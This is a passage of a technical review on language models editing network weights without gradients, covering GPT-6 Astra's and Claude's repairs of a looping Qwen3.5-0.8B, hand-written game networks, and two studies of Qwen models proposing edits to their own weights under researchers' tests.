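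Later findings are mixed. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo et al., 2024) reported more durable edits from changing the parts of a model that look up facts, which suggests that a better theory of the mechanism can help. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found that well-optimized edits at random places could work as well as edits at the places a localization method had picked, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the editor found the right place.

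Such edits also have limits. Zhong and colleagues (2023) built a test called MQuAKE to check whether an edited model also changes its answers to related questions. For example, a model edited to name a new British prime minister should also change its answer about who the prime minister is married to. Edited models usually recalled the new fact but failed most of these follow-up questions. When Gupta and colleagues (2024) used ROME and MEMIT to edit a long series of facts, the models forgot earlier edits and lost other abilities, gradually at first and then suddenly.

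### Removing a direction

ROME adds a response to the table. An even simpler edit takes a response away. Let u be a direction, that is, a pattern across the entries of the hidden state, scaled to have length 1. The edit is

W′ = W − a·u·uᵀ·W

Each column of W is what one unit adds to the hidden state when it is active. The product uᵀW gives the amount of each column that lies along u, and the formula subtracts *a* times that part from the column. If u = (0.6, 0.8), a unit whose column is (2, 1) has 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along u, so the formula subtracts *a* × (1.2, 1.6) from it. A unit whose column is (4, −3) has 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 along u, so the formula leaves it unchanged for any *a*.

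| Strength a | First unit's column | Amount along u | Second unit's column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | (2, 1) | 2 | (4, −3) |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (4, −3) |
| 2 | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | (4, −3) |
| 6 | (−5.2, −8.6) | −10 | (4, −3) |

The edit multiplies the part along the direction u by 1 − a. Only a = 1 removes that part. Larger values reverse it, and a = 6 makes it five times as large in the opposite direction. Kundu cites earlier work of this kind from 2024, in which Arditi and colleagues removed a behavior by taking out a single direction.

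### How Astra stopped the loops

For their main result, Takehi and colleagues put the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B in a Python session and asked GPT-6 Astra to edit them, without using gradients, to make the model better at mathematics. Astra could run up to 50 rounds of forward passes, each on a batch of practice problems or on texts of its choice.

In its thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering, Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. The model's documentation warns of such loops. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt also mentioned looping as a possible problem, so Astra had a hint about what was wrong, but not about how to fix it.

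*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the session from the published logs. After confirming that the model looped, Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair contained a piece of useful reasoning and a version of it that went in circles. Astra ran all eight texts through the model, recorded the hidden states at one layer, and averaged them separately for the two kinds of text. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, was the direction u.

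Astra then tried removing or reversing u in the second MLP matrix of layers 15 and 19. It tested each version on a fresh batch of practice problems, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Practice accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All columns, a = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, a = 2 | 43% |
| All columns, a = 3 | 48% |
| A random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
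| The 64 columns that wrote most along u, a = 6 | 55% |

Astra kept the last version, which covers 64 columns of 1,024 weights in each of two layers, or 131,072 weights in total (0.016% of the model). Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the published weights with the originals and found that the edit reverses what the chosen units write along u and makes it five times as large, whereas Kundu and Maier describe it as subtracting the direction. These units write about 40 to 56% more along u on looping text than on text that finishes, so the reversed output is strongest when the model is looping.

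Astra found the columns by a kind of credit assignment. It measured how much each of the 3,584 units in a layer contributed to u on looping text and picked the largest contributors. A gradient would instead have assigned credit for the wrong answers themselves. Astra guessed that u was related to the wrong answers and needed forward passes to confirm it. The control with a random direction shows that pushing those layers in an arbitrary direction would not have worked.

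The final edit helped on all three tests that Takehi and colleagues ran, including IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Other people have run the published weights and found similar results. Barry measured 50.9% on MATH-500. Syed measured 52.1% when counting only answers that finished.

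It is less clear how reliably Astra can find such an edit. Takehi and colleagues also ran it once at each of the smaller budgets. With 25 rounds of forward passes, MATH-500 rose only to 14.1%, and IFEval reached 39.9%, below the 49.0% it had reached with 10 rounds. Maier points out that one run per budget is too few to tell how much of this was luck. Astra's edits barely helped Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, raising its mathematics score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

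### Simpler routes to the same edit

Takehi and colleagues present these abilities as "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". Goedecke disagrees, and says that a competent researcher faced with a looping model would have written some looping and some normal texts, compared the hidden states, and trimmed the weights that contributed most to the difference. That is very close to what Astra did. Honnibal also thinks a human engineer could have done it, but adds that it is "not nothing" and that AI models of a year or two earlier would have failed. (Goedecke is wrong about one detail. He says the loops began after 32,000 tokens, but the test cut answers off at 32,768, and Syed found that only one or two answers in 500 had finished thinking by 4,096.)

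Wang and colleagues place the edit within a known family of techniques, activation steering, in which researchers push a model's hidden states along a chosen direction while it runs. To see why it belongs there, let v list how much of u the edit adds to each column, which is −a times the column's own amount along u, or zero for columns left alone. If h is the units' activity at some token, the edit adds

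(v · h) u

to the hidden state. So it always pushes along u, by an amount that depends on the units' activity. Wang and colleagues improved on Astra's edit by training the part that decides how hard to push. They credit Astra with one good choice, though. It built u from short texts that it had written for the purpose, and this worked substantially better than using Qwen's real answers.

Barry noticed that once u is fixed, choosing v is a standard optimization problem called a linear program. He labeled tokens from the model's answers as looping or productive, then used a solver to find the smallest v that pushes the looping tokens away from u by at least a set amount and leaves the productive ones almost unchanged. This replaced a search that had taken Astra about 8 hours, and it needed only eight columns per layer instead of 64. Finding u had taken Astra about 15 minutes.

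| Edit | Weights changed | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.1 | 7.0 | 22.9 |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 68.2 | 50.9 | 61.9 |
| Linear program with Astra's u | 16,291 | 69.6 | 51.7 | 59.7 |
| Linear program with an automatic u | 16,271 | 65.4 | 47.8 | 60.4 |

Astra's edit changes slightly fewer than 131,072 weights because rounding left some unchanged. The last row uses no language model as editor. A simple repetition detector labeled the tokens, and the difference between the two groups' average hidden states gave the direction. This direction scored about four points lower than Astra's on the two mathematics tests and no lower on IFEval.

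The linear program also turned out to be unnecessary for this task. *Just sort it! A note on the LP behind rank-one anti-loop edits* (2026) keeps the direction u but picks the units by sorting them on their coefficient of variation (spread divided by average). Over three random seeds, the result was 0.6 points below the linear program's, well within the noise. The note concludes that the direction u is the informative part of the edit, but it covers only one model and one way of producing u. Claude did most of the work for the note in a single day, including choosing what to sort by.

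Conventional algorithms can match Astra's edit once somebody has decided that looping is the problem and that a single direction might carry it. Those ideas required judgment, and an editor that reliably had such ideas would be useful even if a good researcher could have had them too. But a solver could then choose the weights and their values in minutes, so this case provides little evidence that language models are especially good at choosing individual weights.

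### Other repairs of the same fault

Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor. With 10, 25 and 50 rounds of forward passes on 64 practice problems, Claude raised Qwen's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 51.4%, 55.2% and 58.1% respectively. The best edit also raised Qwen's scores on the other two tests, from 11.6% to 68.2% on GSM8K and from 22.2% to 54.2% on IFEval. Unlike Astra, Claude left the middle layers alone and worked at the output, where Qwen scores every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities.

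One part of the edit shrank all the scores by the same factor. Suppose the next token of a loop has a score of 4 and the only other candidate has a score of 2. The model then continues the loop 88% of the time. Halving both scores lowers this to 73%, which gives the model more chances to break out. Shrinking the scores has the same effect as raising the temperature, which users can do without an edit. The other part changed the scores of two particular tokens, the word "Wait" and the marker that ends the model's thinking, presumably to make "Wait" less likely and the marker more likely.

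Kundu tested the temperature part on its own. It raised MATH-500 to 20.9–22.1%, about a third of the total gain, and accounted for nearly all of the gain on IFEval. Without this control, a reader might have credited the whole improvement to insight into the network. On Gemma 3 270M, Claude did no better than Astra, with a change of −0.8 points that could easily be zero.

In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked at how often such searches succeed. They had Astra edit two sizes of Qwen3.5 on seven kinds of task, in 16 searches of 50 requests each, and did not let it change the output stage that Claude had used. Three of the searches aimed to improve the small model's mathematics, and its scores rose by 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. All three edits were to the same matrix in the last layer. The best edit changed 1,023 weights and the other two changed over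 a million each, so an edit's size is a poor guide to its effect.

The table shows the scores Hu and colleagues report on held-out problems. The first row has the better of the two large gains in mathematics. A star means that Astra tried an edit but kept the original weights.

| Task | 0.8B before | 0.8B after | 9B before | 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.35 | 37.80 | 97.70 | 97.35* |
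| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 25.25 | 29.67 | 80.05 | 81.06* |
| Medicine (MedXpertQA) | 10.57 | 10.81* | 34.57 | 33.46* |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 34.17 | 35.07* | 82.89 | 82.15* |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 21.40 | 58.12 | 89.30 | 91.14 |
| Science problems (SciBench) | 1.38 | 18.49 | 72.46 | 75.49 |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.54 | 3.08 |

Astra kept the original weights in six of the 16 searches, and none of the six edits it rejected would have added more than about one point. Practice scores alone would have been badly misleading, because picking the best of many attempts on a small set of problems tends to pick the luckiest one. On mathematics with the 9-billion-weight model, the best edit gained 29.69 points on the practice problems but lost 0.35 on the held-out problems.

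Any gains on the larger model were small. The gain in programming was equivalent to solving one more problem out of 65. Part of the reason is that the model already answered 97.7% of the mathematics problems correctly, which left little room for improvement. But its score in medicine was only 34.57%, and Astra found no improvement there.

In the small model, the edits probably repaired much the same fault on several tasks. The model scored 21.48% on SciBench with the edit Astra had made for mathematics, unchanged, and 18.49% with the edit Astra had made for SciBench. The edit for following instructions raised the model's mathematics score from 8.35% to 21.40%.

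Syed found another repair, which uses gradients. He had the model answer practice problems with thinking switched off, kept the correct answers, and rewrote them in the format of the thinking mode. He then trained the model on them, updating only the weights with the largest gradients. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, training 140 weights raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4% to 39.0%. Most of those weights were in the first three layers, and their combined changes had much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the hidden state at every token.

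The four repairs act on the first layers, the middle layers, the last layer and the output. This fits what Hase and colleagues found for facts. A change in any of many places can stop a fault, and knowing where the fault shows up doesn't show which place to change. Syed also found that the choice of weights matters a great deal for very small edits to this model, but much less for edits about the size of Astra's. With 1,398 weights, training random ones brought the score only to 16.3%, compared with 42.9% for those with the largest gradients. With 139,750 weights, about as many as in Astra's edit, random ones did just as well, at 43.4%.

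### Repair or new ability

Takehi and colleagues concede that their edit removed an obstacle to an ability the model already had, and that they could not add an ability it lacked. The failure on Gemma is consistent with this, and so is a comparison that the original study did not make. With thinking switched off, Qwen3.5-0.8B seldom has this problem, and Syed found that the unedited model then scores 41.0% on MATH-500. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent run that gave 44 to 52% with the original token limit, and notes that Qwen ships the model with thinking off. The edited model with thinking on therefore did about as well as the unedited model in its default mode. With thinking off, Astra's edit did not help, and the model scored 37.2%.

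A repair may be able to do more than bring a model back to where it was. Astra's edit and Syed's fail in opposite ways. With Astra's, the model thinks for a long time and often runs out of tokens, but when it finishes it is right 76.8% of the time. With Syed's edit of 1,398 weights, it nearly always finishes but is right on only 52.2% of those answers. Syed added a larger version of his edit, at half strength, to Astra's and got 62.2%, about 10 points more than with Astra's alone and well above anything reported for the unedited model. Long reasoning evidently helps this model if it can finish. Syed's explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that Astra's edit improves how the model reasons and his own makes it stop once it is done.

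The same limit applies to gradient descent when its only training data is the model's own answers. Syed also trained a LoRA on the same material, changing 409 million weights, and it scored 41.0%, no better than his small edits. To acquire an ability, a model needs information it doesn't have, from new examples or a more knowledgeable editor. Astra was far better at mathematics than Qwen3.5-0.8B, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it transferred any mathematical knowledge.

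*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* comes closer to teaching, because its editors wrote into the weights what the model would otherwise have learned from examples in its prompt. The finished edits matched fine-tuning, but when unfinished attempts are counted, one of the four editors did worse than fine-tuning. This is still a borderline case of teaching, since a model that can do a task after seeing sixteen examples already has most of what the task requires.

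ROME adds a new fact to a model, and it uses gradients to work out how to express the fact in the model's internal format. It would be new for a language model to work this out by reasoning instead. None of the repairs of Qwen required this, because in each case Qwen already had the ability and only had to stop repeating itself.

### Networks written from nothing

Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the rules and source code of three simple video games and had it write a network for each, starting from all zeros, so it couldn't have been uncovering an ability hidden in the network. As described earlier, Astra's network won by a wide margin in Breakout but lost to a network trained for a long time in Seaquest. In Asterix, Astra's network scored 53.2, while a network trained with PPO scored 25.8 after 100 million steps and 55.2 after 500 million.

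For Go on a nine-by-nine board, Astra could write programs to fill in the network's roughly 1.5 million weights and test the network in up to 50 rounds of 128 games. The table gives the share of games the network won against trained networks.

| Opponent | No test games | 50 rounds of test games |
|---|---|---|
| Two small networks | 54–55% | 81–84% |
| A network of the same size, trained on 20.5 million games | 26–43% | 70–79% |

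The main objection to these results is that Astra compiled a program it already knew into weights. A textbook problem called Mountain Car shows what this means. A car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. A well-known solution is to push in whatever direction the car is already moving. If s is the car's speed, positive to the right, a network can do this with two weights:

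score for pushing right = 100 · s

score for pushing left = −100 · s

The network picks the higher score. Nobody had to search for these weights, because they restate the rule. A larger network can hold more complicated rules the same way. According to Maier, Astra's Breakout network computes where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. Its Go network tracks which groups of stones are close to capture and which are safe.

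Kundu's replication supports this reading. Claude wrote networks for five tasks without feedback, and on four of the tasks they beat networks trained for 100,000 steps, a weak baseline. Claude also repaired a network that never got a car up a hill, raising its success rate from 0 to 100%, and one that left a spacecraft hovering instead of landing it, raising its success rate from 0 to 85.6%. Each of these networks carried out a textbook method. Claude's Go network, written without any testing, won 85 to 94% of its games, but against much weaker opponents than Astra's.

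People could write a network's weights without gradients before language models could. Goedecke observes that any simple program can also be written as a network, and that people have made such networks by hand. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) lists earlier systems that build or compile weights automatically, including one by Lindner and colleagues (2023) that turns programs into transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Maier adds that nobody made the obvious comparison between the networks and the same rules run as ordinary code, so it is unclear whether putting the rules into weights gained anything.

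Takehi and colleagues report one repair that is harder to explain as a textbook method. In a physics game, a trained network drove a car into a ramp and stalled every time because it didn't back up first to gain speed. Astra received the weights and a recording of one failed attempt. In a single reply, without tools, it changed 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. Here Astra had to fit its rule into weights that training had already set, though the result comes from only one edit on one task.

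The improvement in Go also came from more than compilation. Between the first and second columns of the table, Astra had at most 6,400 test games to learn from, and it went from losing most games against the larger opponent to winning most of them. The opponent had needed about 3,000 times as many games to reach its level. However, Astra started with a good knowledge of Go, which the opponent had to discover. The opponent also came from the researchers' own training run and was much weaker than a serious Go program. Astra wrote only one network for each budget, so some of the difference may be chance. Even so, a designer who can explain why a game was lost, and then change the rule responsible, seems to get far more out of each game than gradient descent does. This worked because Astra had written the network itself and knew what each part was for, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about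 the weights of a trained language model.

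## Language models that edit their own weights

Two studies from November 2026 tested whether a model can improve by editing itself, without a stronger editor. Fan and colleagues let Qwen3.5-27B run experiments on itself, choose what to change, and decide whether to keep each change. Ling and colleagues asked the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B only to suggest edits, while an ordinary program tested them and kept those that raised the model's score. Both models got better at mathematics, but it is less clear how much their own reasoning contributed.

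### One session, from diagnosis to edit

In Fan and colleagues' sessions, the model takes one action per turn. It can run code on its weights up to 200 times and request forward passes up to 20 times. Each request either runs the model on practice problems with and without the current edit, using the same random seeds, or returns the hidden states for texts the model chooses. Edits apply only during these test runs, so the model doing the editing is in effect a frozen copy.

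The rules excluded some easy gains. The model could not change its output layer or multiply a whole tensor by one number, which can act like a change of temperature. The instructions also prohibited edits that would make it stop thinking early regardless of the problem. Claude's edit of the small Qwen model would have broken these rules because it worked at the output.

In its first session, the model could use up to 16,384 tokens per answer. Testing was so slow that it made only seven requests before its time ran out. It found an answer that ended by repeating the same four sentences, and noticed that the hidden states returned to nearly the same values every 32 tokens. It compared these states with those from one answer that had finished, then edited ten matrices to weaken the difference. The edit helped on ten problems the model had picked because its answers looped, but made almost no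 difference on a broader set of 30, so the model decided to withdraw it.

Fan and colleagues then ran a session with a lower limit of 4,096 tokens to make each test faster. This also changed the fault. Most answers still ran out of tokens, but now because they were too long, and none ended in a loop.

In the session described earlier, edits to late layers did harm and a weaker edit to an early layer helped. The model first edited layers 56 and 48 of 64, where the hidden states of finished and unfinished answers differed most. When those edits failed, it proposed that the wordiness might start in earlier layers. It measured the difference at layers 0 to 32, found that it started small and grew with depth, and chose layer 8. At that layer, it averaged the hidden states of 20 finished answers and those of 20 unfinished answers, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction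 to edit. It then removed 5% of that direction from the two matrices that write the layer's output.

It used its last three requests to test this edit on practice problems, with three answers to each problem. Each test included the problems from the one before.

| Problems | Accuracy without edit | Accuracy with edit | Answers right only with edit | Answers right only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
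| 20 | 11.7% | 15.0% | 4 | 2 |
| 30 | 13.3% | 14.4% | 6 | 5 |
| 39 | 20.5% | 29.1% | 14 | 4 |

After the model submitted the edit, Fan and colleagues tested it on 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers per problem and the full limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. The edited model got 289 answers right that the unedited model got wrong, and the unedited model got 247 right that the edited model got wrong. If the edit had no effect, a gain this large would still happen about 4% of the time, so the evidence that it helped is fairly weak. In the model's own tests, the average gain over the 39 problems was 7.3 points. One likely reason for the difference is that many of the answers that needed the edit to finish within 4,096 tokens would have finished without it within 16,384.

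### Eight sessions with a final check

Fan and colleagues saw larger gains after they changed the procedure. They let the model test up to four edits side by side in one request, and they set aside 300 practice problems that the model could not read during the session. Before the model submitted an edit, their program tested it once on 256 of these problems, and the model could then submit or withdraw it. They ran eight such sessions, which differed only in the random seed for the model's replies.

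| Session | Edit that reached the final check | Change in the check (points) | Change on the 490 held-out problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | A measured direction subtracted five times over in the last layer | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 5 | Log decay rate raised by 0.5 in 1 layer | +0.2 | withdrawn |
| 6 | Log decay rate lowered by 0.5 in 9 layers | +0.2 | withdrawn |
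| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | +2.5 | +6.6 |

In the other three sessions, the model withdrew because every edit it tried failed its own tests, which brought the total to five withdrawals in eight sessions. The gains from sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be luck, but the gain from session 1 could easily be. In two sessions under an earlier version of this procedure, the model had submitted no edits.

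Four of the five edits in the table change how quickly the model forgets. Three quarters of Qwen3.5's layers use linear attention. An ordinary attention layer can look back at every earlier token, but a linear-attention layer keeps a memory of fixed size and loses part of it at each new token. The share of its memory that a head keeps from one token to the next is

share kept = exp(−e^A × softplus(z + b))

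where A is the log decay rate, b is the time-step bias, z depends on the current token, and softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive. A and b are weights, and raising either one makes the head forget faster. A head that keeps 95% per token has 36% of an old memory left after 20 tokens. Raising b by 0.5 can multiply the rate of forgetting by as much as 1.65, which would leave only 18%.

According to the model, its best edit worked because faster forgetting keeps long reasoning from getting stuck. This is plausible, but the evaluation didn't test that explanation. The gain does seem to come mostly from more answers finishing within the token limit. With the edit from session 8, the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell by 7.5 points, from 33.6% to 26.1%, while accuracy rose by 6.6 points. With the edit from session 2, the share fell by 4.8 points and accuracy rose by 4.0 points.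 The held-out problems were all mathematics, so they don't show whether the edits harmed anything else.

The final check was a poor guide to which edit was best. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points in the check, but one turned out to be worth 0.5 points and the other 6.6. The check was noisy, with a standard error of 1.2 points for these two edits, and it allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer. A model that used this check to choose among its own edits would have kept the one from session 2.

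The three edits submitted over the eight sessions reached accuracies of 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%, in that order, and Fan and colleagues stress that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises". But each session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one instead of adding to it. The sequence is little evidence of progress from session to session, because three different results in random order will be in rising order one time in six.

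The study also reports no random-search control, which would use the same tests and budget but replace the model's proposals with random ones. This control matters most for the edit from session 8, because that edit is so simple. Qwen3.5's editable layers contain about 20 kinds of tensor. A script that shifted every tensor of one kind by the same amount, and tried ten amounts for each kind, would have only about 200 edits to test. Nobody has reported how well such a script would do on this model. The edit from session 2 is better evidence of the model's contribution, because it used a direction measured from hidden states, and a random direction would be unlikely to match it.

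### Repairing a damaged copy

An edit can fail because the editor is bad at editing or because no simple edit would help. To distinguish these causes, Fan and colleagues used the damaged copy described earlier, whose fault they had introduced. The model's full repair raised the copy's accuracy from 0% to 33.0%. Applying only its change to the one matrix it had named raised accuracy to 55.0%. With only its changes to the other 19 matrices, the copy solved one problem out of 200.

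The undamaged model did all the reasoning, but every weight and answer it saw came from the damaged copy. Its code could have opened the original weights on disk, so Fan and colleagues checked all 573 code runs in the nine analyzed sessions that predated the final check. None of the runs had opened a weight file.

The model shrank the oversized weights but did not recover their original values. The repaired rows had essentially no correlation with the original ones and were still about ten times too large overall. This was good enough because the copy evidently didn't need the original values. Fan and colleagues found that, on 24 easy problems, the copy did about as well as the undamaged model when the noise was 20 or 60 times the normal spread, and broke only when it was 200 times. Finding and shrinking oversized weights is much easier than finding new values that improve an undamaged model.

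The repair also worked on tasks the model had not used to find it. On six sets of problems with images, the damaged copy scored 7.3%, the repaired copy 70.2% and the undamaged model 84.3%. This is useful for anyone with a corrupted model and no clean backup, as long as a healthy model is available to do the repair.

### Does the ability depend on size?

Fan and colleagues conclude that self-editing "emerges with scale", because three smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. When the model with 2 billion weights tried to edit itself, nine in ten of its code runs failed. It never requested a forward pass, and its output described it as "a text model without actual neural network weights".

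The 4-billion-weight model did test its edits, which were guesses such as adding random noise. In 17 tests, the unedited model solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited one solved none. The model kept adding edits until it had changed 240 tensors, then withdrew them all at the end. The 9-billion-weight model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show harm. The edit it submitted lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

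Neither model could repair its damaged copy. The smaller model placed the fault six layers too late. The larger model ran code that printed the spread of every matrix of the relevant kind. The damaged matrix's spread was about eight times that of any other, but the model did not comment on this.

These mistakes are informative, but each model had only one complete session per task. The 27-billion-weight model had at least twelve sessions on its own weights, counting the two under the earlier version of the final check, and three produced a statistically significant gain. If the 9-billion-weight model had the same chance of success, a single session would still fail about three times in four. At the token limit that all four sizes shared, the largest model did not improve itself either, though it recognized this and withdrew its edit. Fan and colleagues also stopped one session with each of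 three models and did not analyze those sessions. Larger models are probably better at editing their own weights, but the study can't show how much better or at what size the ability appears.

### A small model in a loop

Ling and colleagues showed that an even smaller model can improve itself if a program does the testing. In their experiment, Qwen3.5-0.8B is both solver and editor. As the solver, it answers mathematics questions with its thinking mode on. As the editor, it is given a list of its 318 editable tensors and some of the solver's recent answers, picks one or two tensors, and reads statistics and up to 64 values from each. Then, with thinking turned off, it proposes an edit, choosing from seven operations such as multiplying a block of weights by a number, adding a number to it, or setting it to zero. The program forces each proposal into a valid format.

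The program applies the edit to a copy and scores the copy on two batches of practice questions. It keeps the edit if the total score rises enough and neither batch gets worse. The edited model then serves as both editor and solver, so unlike the 27-billion-weight model, this editor changes along with the solver.

Ling and colleagues used two versions of this loop. The first listed the tensors in random order, used batches of 32 questions, and kept an edit if it gained at least one correct answer. The second listed the tensors layer by layer and had the editor pick a layer first. It used batches of 128 questions and kept an edit only if it gained at least three correct answers. They designed the second version after seeing the results of the first.

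The highest scores came from continuing the shuffled version's best models under the layer-by-layer version. GSM8K rose from 11.8% to 62.2% and MATH-500 from 7.0% to 32.2%. But these are the best of many runs, which Ling and colleagues selected using separate validation questions. To measure what an ordinary run achieves, they also chose six runs per test in advance and evaluated all of them, regardless of how they went. These runs used the layer-by-layer version from the start and gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

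Even the best gains look less impressive next to those from changing the model's settings. In *Steering Out of the Loop*, Yang, Wang and Bai (2026) tested the unedited model on the same two benchmarks with the same token limit. It scored 13.7% and 7.6%, slightly higher than Ling and colleagues' baselines.

| Qwen3.5-0.8B | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-edited, average of the ordinary runs | about 36.5% | about 14.7% |
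| Self-edited, highest score | 62.2% | 32.2% |
| Unedited, temperature raised from 0.6 to 1.0 | 33.2% | 17.6% |
| Unedited, thinking turned off | 58.1% | 48.6% |

An ordinary self-editing run achieved about as much as raising the temperature. Compared with turning thinking off, the best run did slightly better on GSM8K and much worse on MATH-500.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether Astra's edit of this model had added any ability. They took the 426 MATH-500 problems on which the unedited model had looped in all four attempts, and gave it 32 more attempts under eight changes to how it generates text, such as a higher temperature or a forced end to its thinking. 97.7% of the edited model's correct answers on these problems were to problems that the unedited model also solved in at least one of those attempts. Nobody has run this test on a self-edited model, but the result would probably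 be similar, because Ling and colleagues found that almost every answer their edits made correct was one the original model had never finished.

### How the small model chose its edits

The best GSM8K score from a run that started with the original model was 61.0%, and the proposal that produced it shows how little the model understood. The editor picked layer 0 and read the first two tensors in that layer's list. The second was A, the log decay rate, whose values averaged −1.979. The editor multiplied part of the first tensor by −1.979 and added −1.979 to every value of A. It said it was undoing somebody's mistaken multiplication of these weights by that number, but that would require dividing. Even so, with this edit the solver got 78 questions right on one practice batch, up from 12, and 87 on the other, up from 20.

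In the formula for forgetting, adding −1.979 to A makes a head forget about seven times more slowly. The example head, which had 36% of an old memory left after 20 tokens, would have 87% left. The 27-billion-weight model's best edit instead made its layers forget faster. The models and layers differ, so each edit may be right for its own model, but the two edits don't establish a general rule for whether to raise or lower the forgetting rate.

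Most of the editor's 11,580 proposals were much worse. The program discarded 69% of them as invalid, mainly because they repeated an earlier edit or rescaled a whole tensor, which the instructions prohibited. It kept only 12% of the valid ones. Between 9% and 28% of the numbers in valid edits were copies of a statistic the editor had just read. The editor never used the operation that removes a direction. Its explanations were often empty or about a different block of weights. One consisted only of the sentence "The cost of one chair is $11," which the editor had copied from a solver's answer to a word problem.

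The order of the list largely determined where the model edited. When the list started with layer 0, 62% of the valid edits were in that layer, compared with 2.9% when the list was shuffled, which is a little below the layer's share of the tensors. All 15 selected models from the layer-by-layer version had an edit to A in layer 0, and none of the nine from the shuffled version did. The model therefore seems to have found its most useful tensor by starting at the top of the list. Ling and colleagues did not reverse the order, which would have tested this directly.

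The program also kept some bad edits. In the shuffled version, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on the validation questions, because an edit could pass on small batches by luck.

### Would random edits have done as well?

To measure what the model's proposals contributed, Ling and colleagues replaced the editor with a program that picked tensors, positions and operations at random. They left the rest of the shuffled version unchanged. On GSM8K, the best model from random search scored 32.8%, compared with 31.9% for self-editing. On MATH-500, random search found no improvement with the same budget, while self-editing reached 17.3%. With about 70% more edits to try, random search reached 13.6%.

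The model's proposals were somewhat better than random on one test and no better on the other. But Ling and colleagues did not try random search in the layer-by-layer version, which produced all the largest gains. That version had larger practice batches and a stricter rule for keeping edits, which would help random search too. A program that picked tensors from the top of the list might have found the same edit to layer 0. Without random search as a control, we can't tell much from the scores of 61.0% and 62.2% about how much the model's choices helped.

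They also tried 352 single random edits per test, without any search. They scored each edited model on 128 questions and compared the change in score with a noise band, the middle 90% of the changes seen when the unedited model answered again with a different seed. On GSM8K, 24 edits landed above the band and 78 below it. If no edit had any effect, about 18 (5% of 352) would land above the band by chance, so 24 is only a small excess.

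At least one of the edits did improve the model, though. Ling and colleagues rescored the best eight on 512 further questions, then ran the top scorer on the full GSM8K test, where it got 22.3%, nearly double the original score. This edit multiplied 4,096 weights by −2. The best random edit for MATH-500 scored 14.0%, twice the original score.

Self-editing could still do better than any of these. On both sets of 128 questions, the best model from the shuffled version gained more than any of the 352 random edits. But this comparison favors self-editing, because that model came from a search over many proposals, while each random edit was a single try.

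### What found the right weights

In Ling and colleagues' experiment, credit assignment came mostly from outside the model. The list directed the model to layer 0, and the program's tests identified the few proposals that worked. The program could measure an edit's effect after it was made, but the model showed no sign of being able to predict that effect.

Qwen3.5-27B did more of the work itself. It read its failed answers, measured what distinguished them from successful ones, and used the difference to construct an edit. This is a form of credit assignment, and it narrows the search from billions of weights to a direction and a layer. But the measurement did not reliably show which layer to edit. In the session that ended at layer 8, the hidden states differed most in the late layers, but editing those layers made the model worse. In session 2 of the later series, the model edited the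 last layer along the same kind of direction and gained 4.0 points. That edit reversed the part of the layer's output along the direction and made it four times as large, whereas the edit to layer 8 removed only 5% of that part. The model had to test combinations of layer and strength to find one that worked, and most of its sessions ended without one.

Researchers can target loops precisely with gradient training. Syed cites Final Token Preference Optimization, which trains a model against the first token of a loop. It reduced looping in Qwen3.5-4B from 22.9% to 1% when the model always chose its most likely next token. With this method, a model learns from a single token what Fan and colleagues' model had to infer from whole answers.

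No one seems to have replicated either self-editing study. Kundu's replication covered only experiments in which one model reads or edits another.

### Whether the gains compound

Self-improvement compounds if an improved model finds better edits than the original would. Fan and colleagues did not test this, because every session used the original model as the editor and started from the original weights. For future work, they suggest letting an edited model run the next session.

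Ling and colleagues tested this by comparing the frozen editor mentioned earlier with an editor that received every improvement. The two performed about equally well on average, so becoming a better solver did not make the model a noticeably better editor.

The continued runs show little sign that improvements compound. One model went from 28.7% to 62.2% on GSM8K after eight more rounds, but most of the runs' gains came soon after the switch to the layer-by-layer version, when they found the edit to layer 0. A run that started from the original model, without the earlier improvements, had already reached 61.0% with that version.

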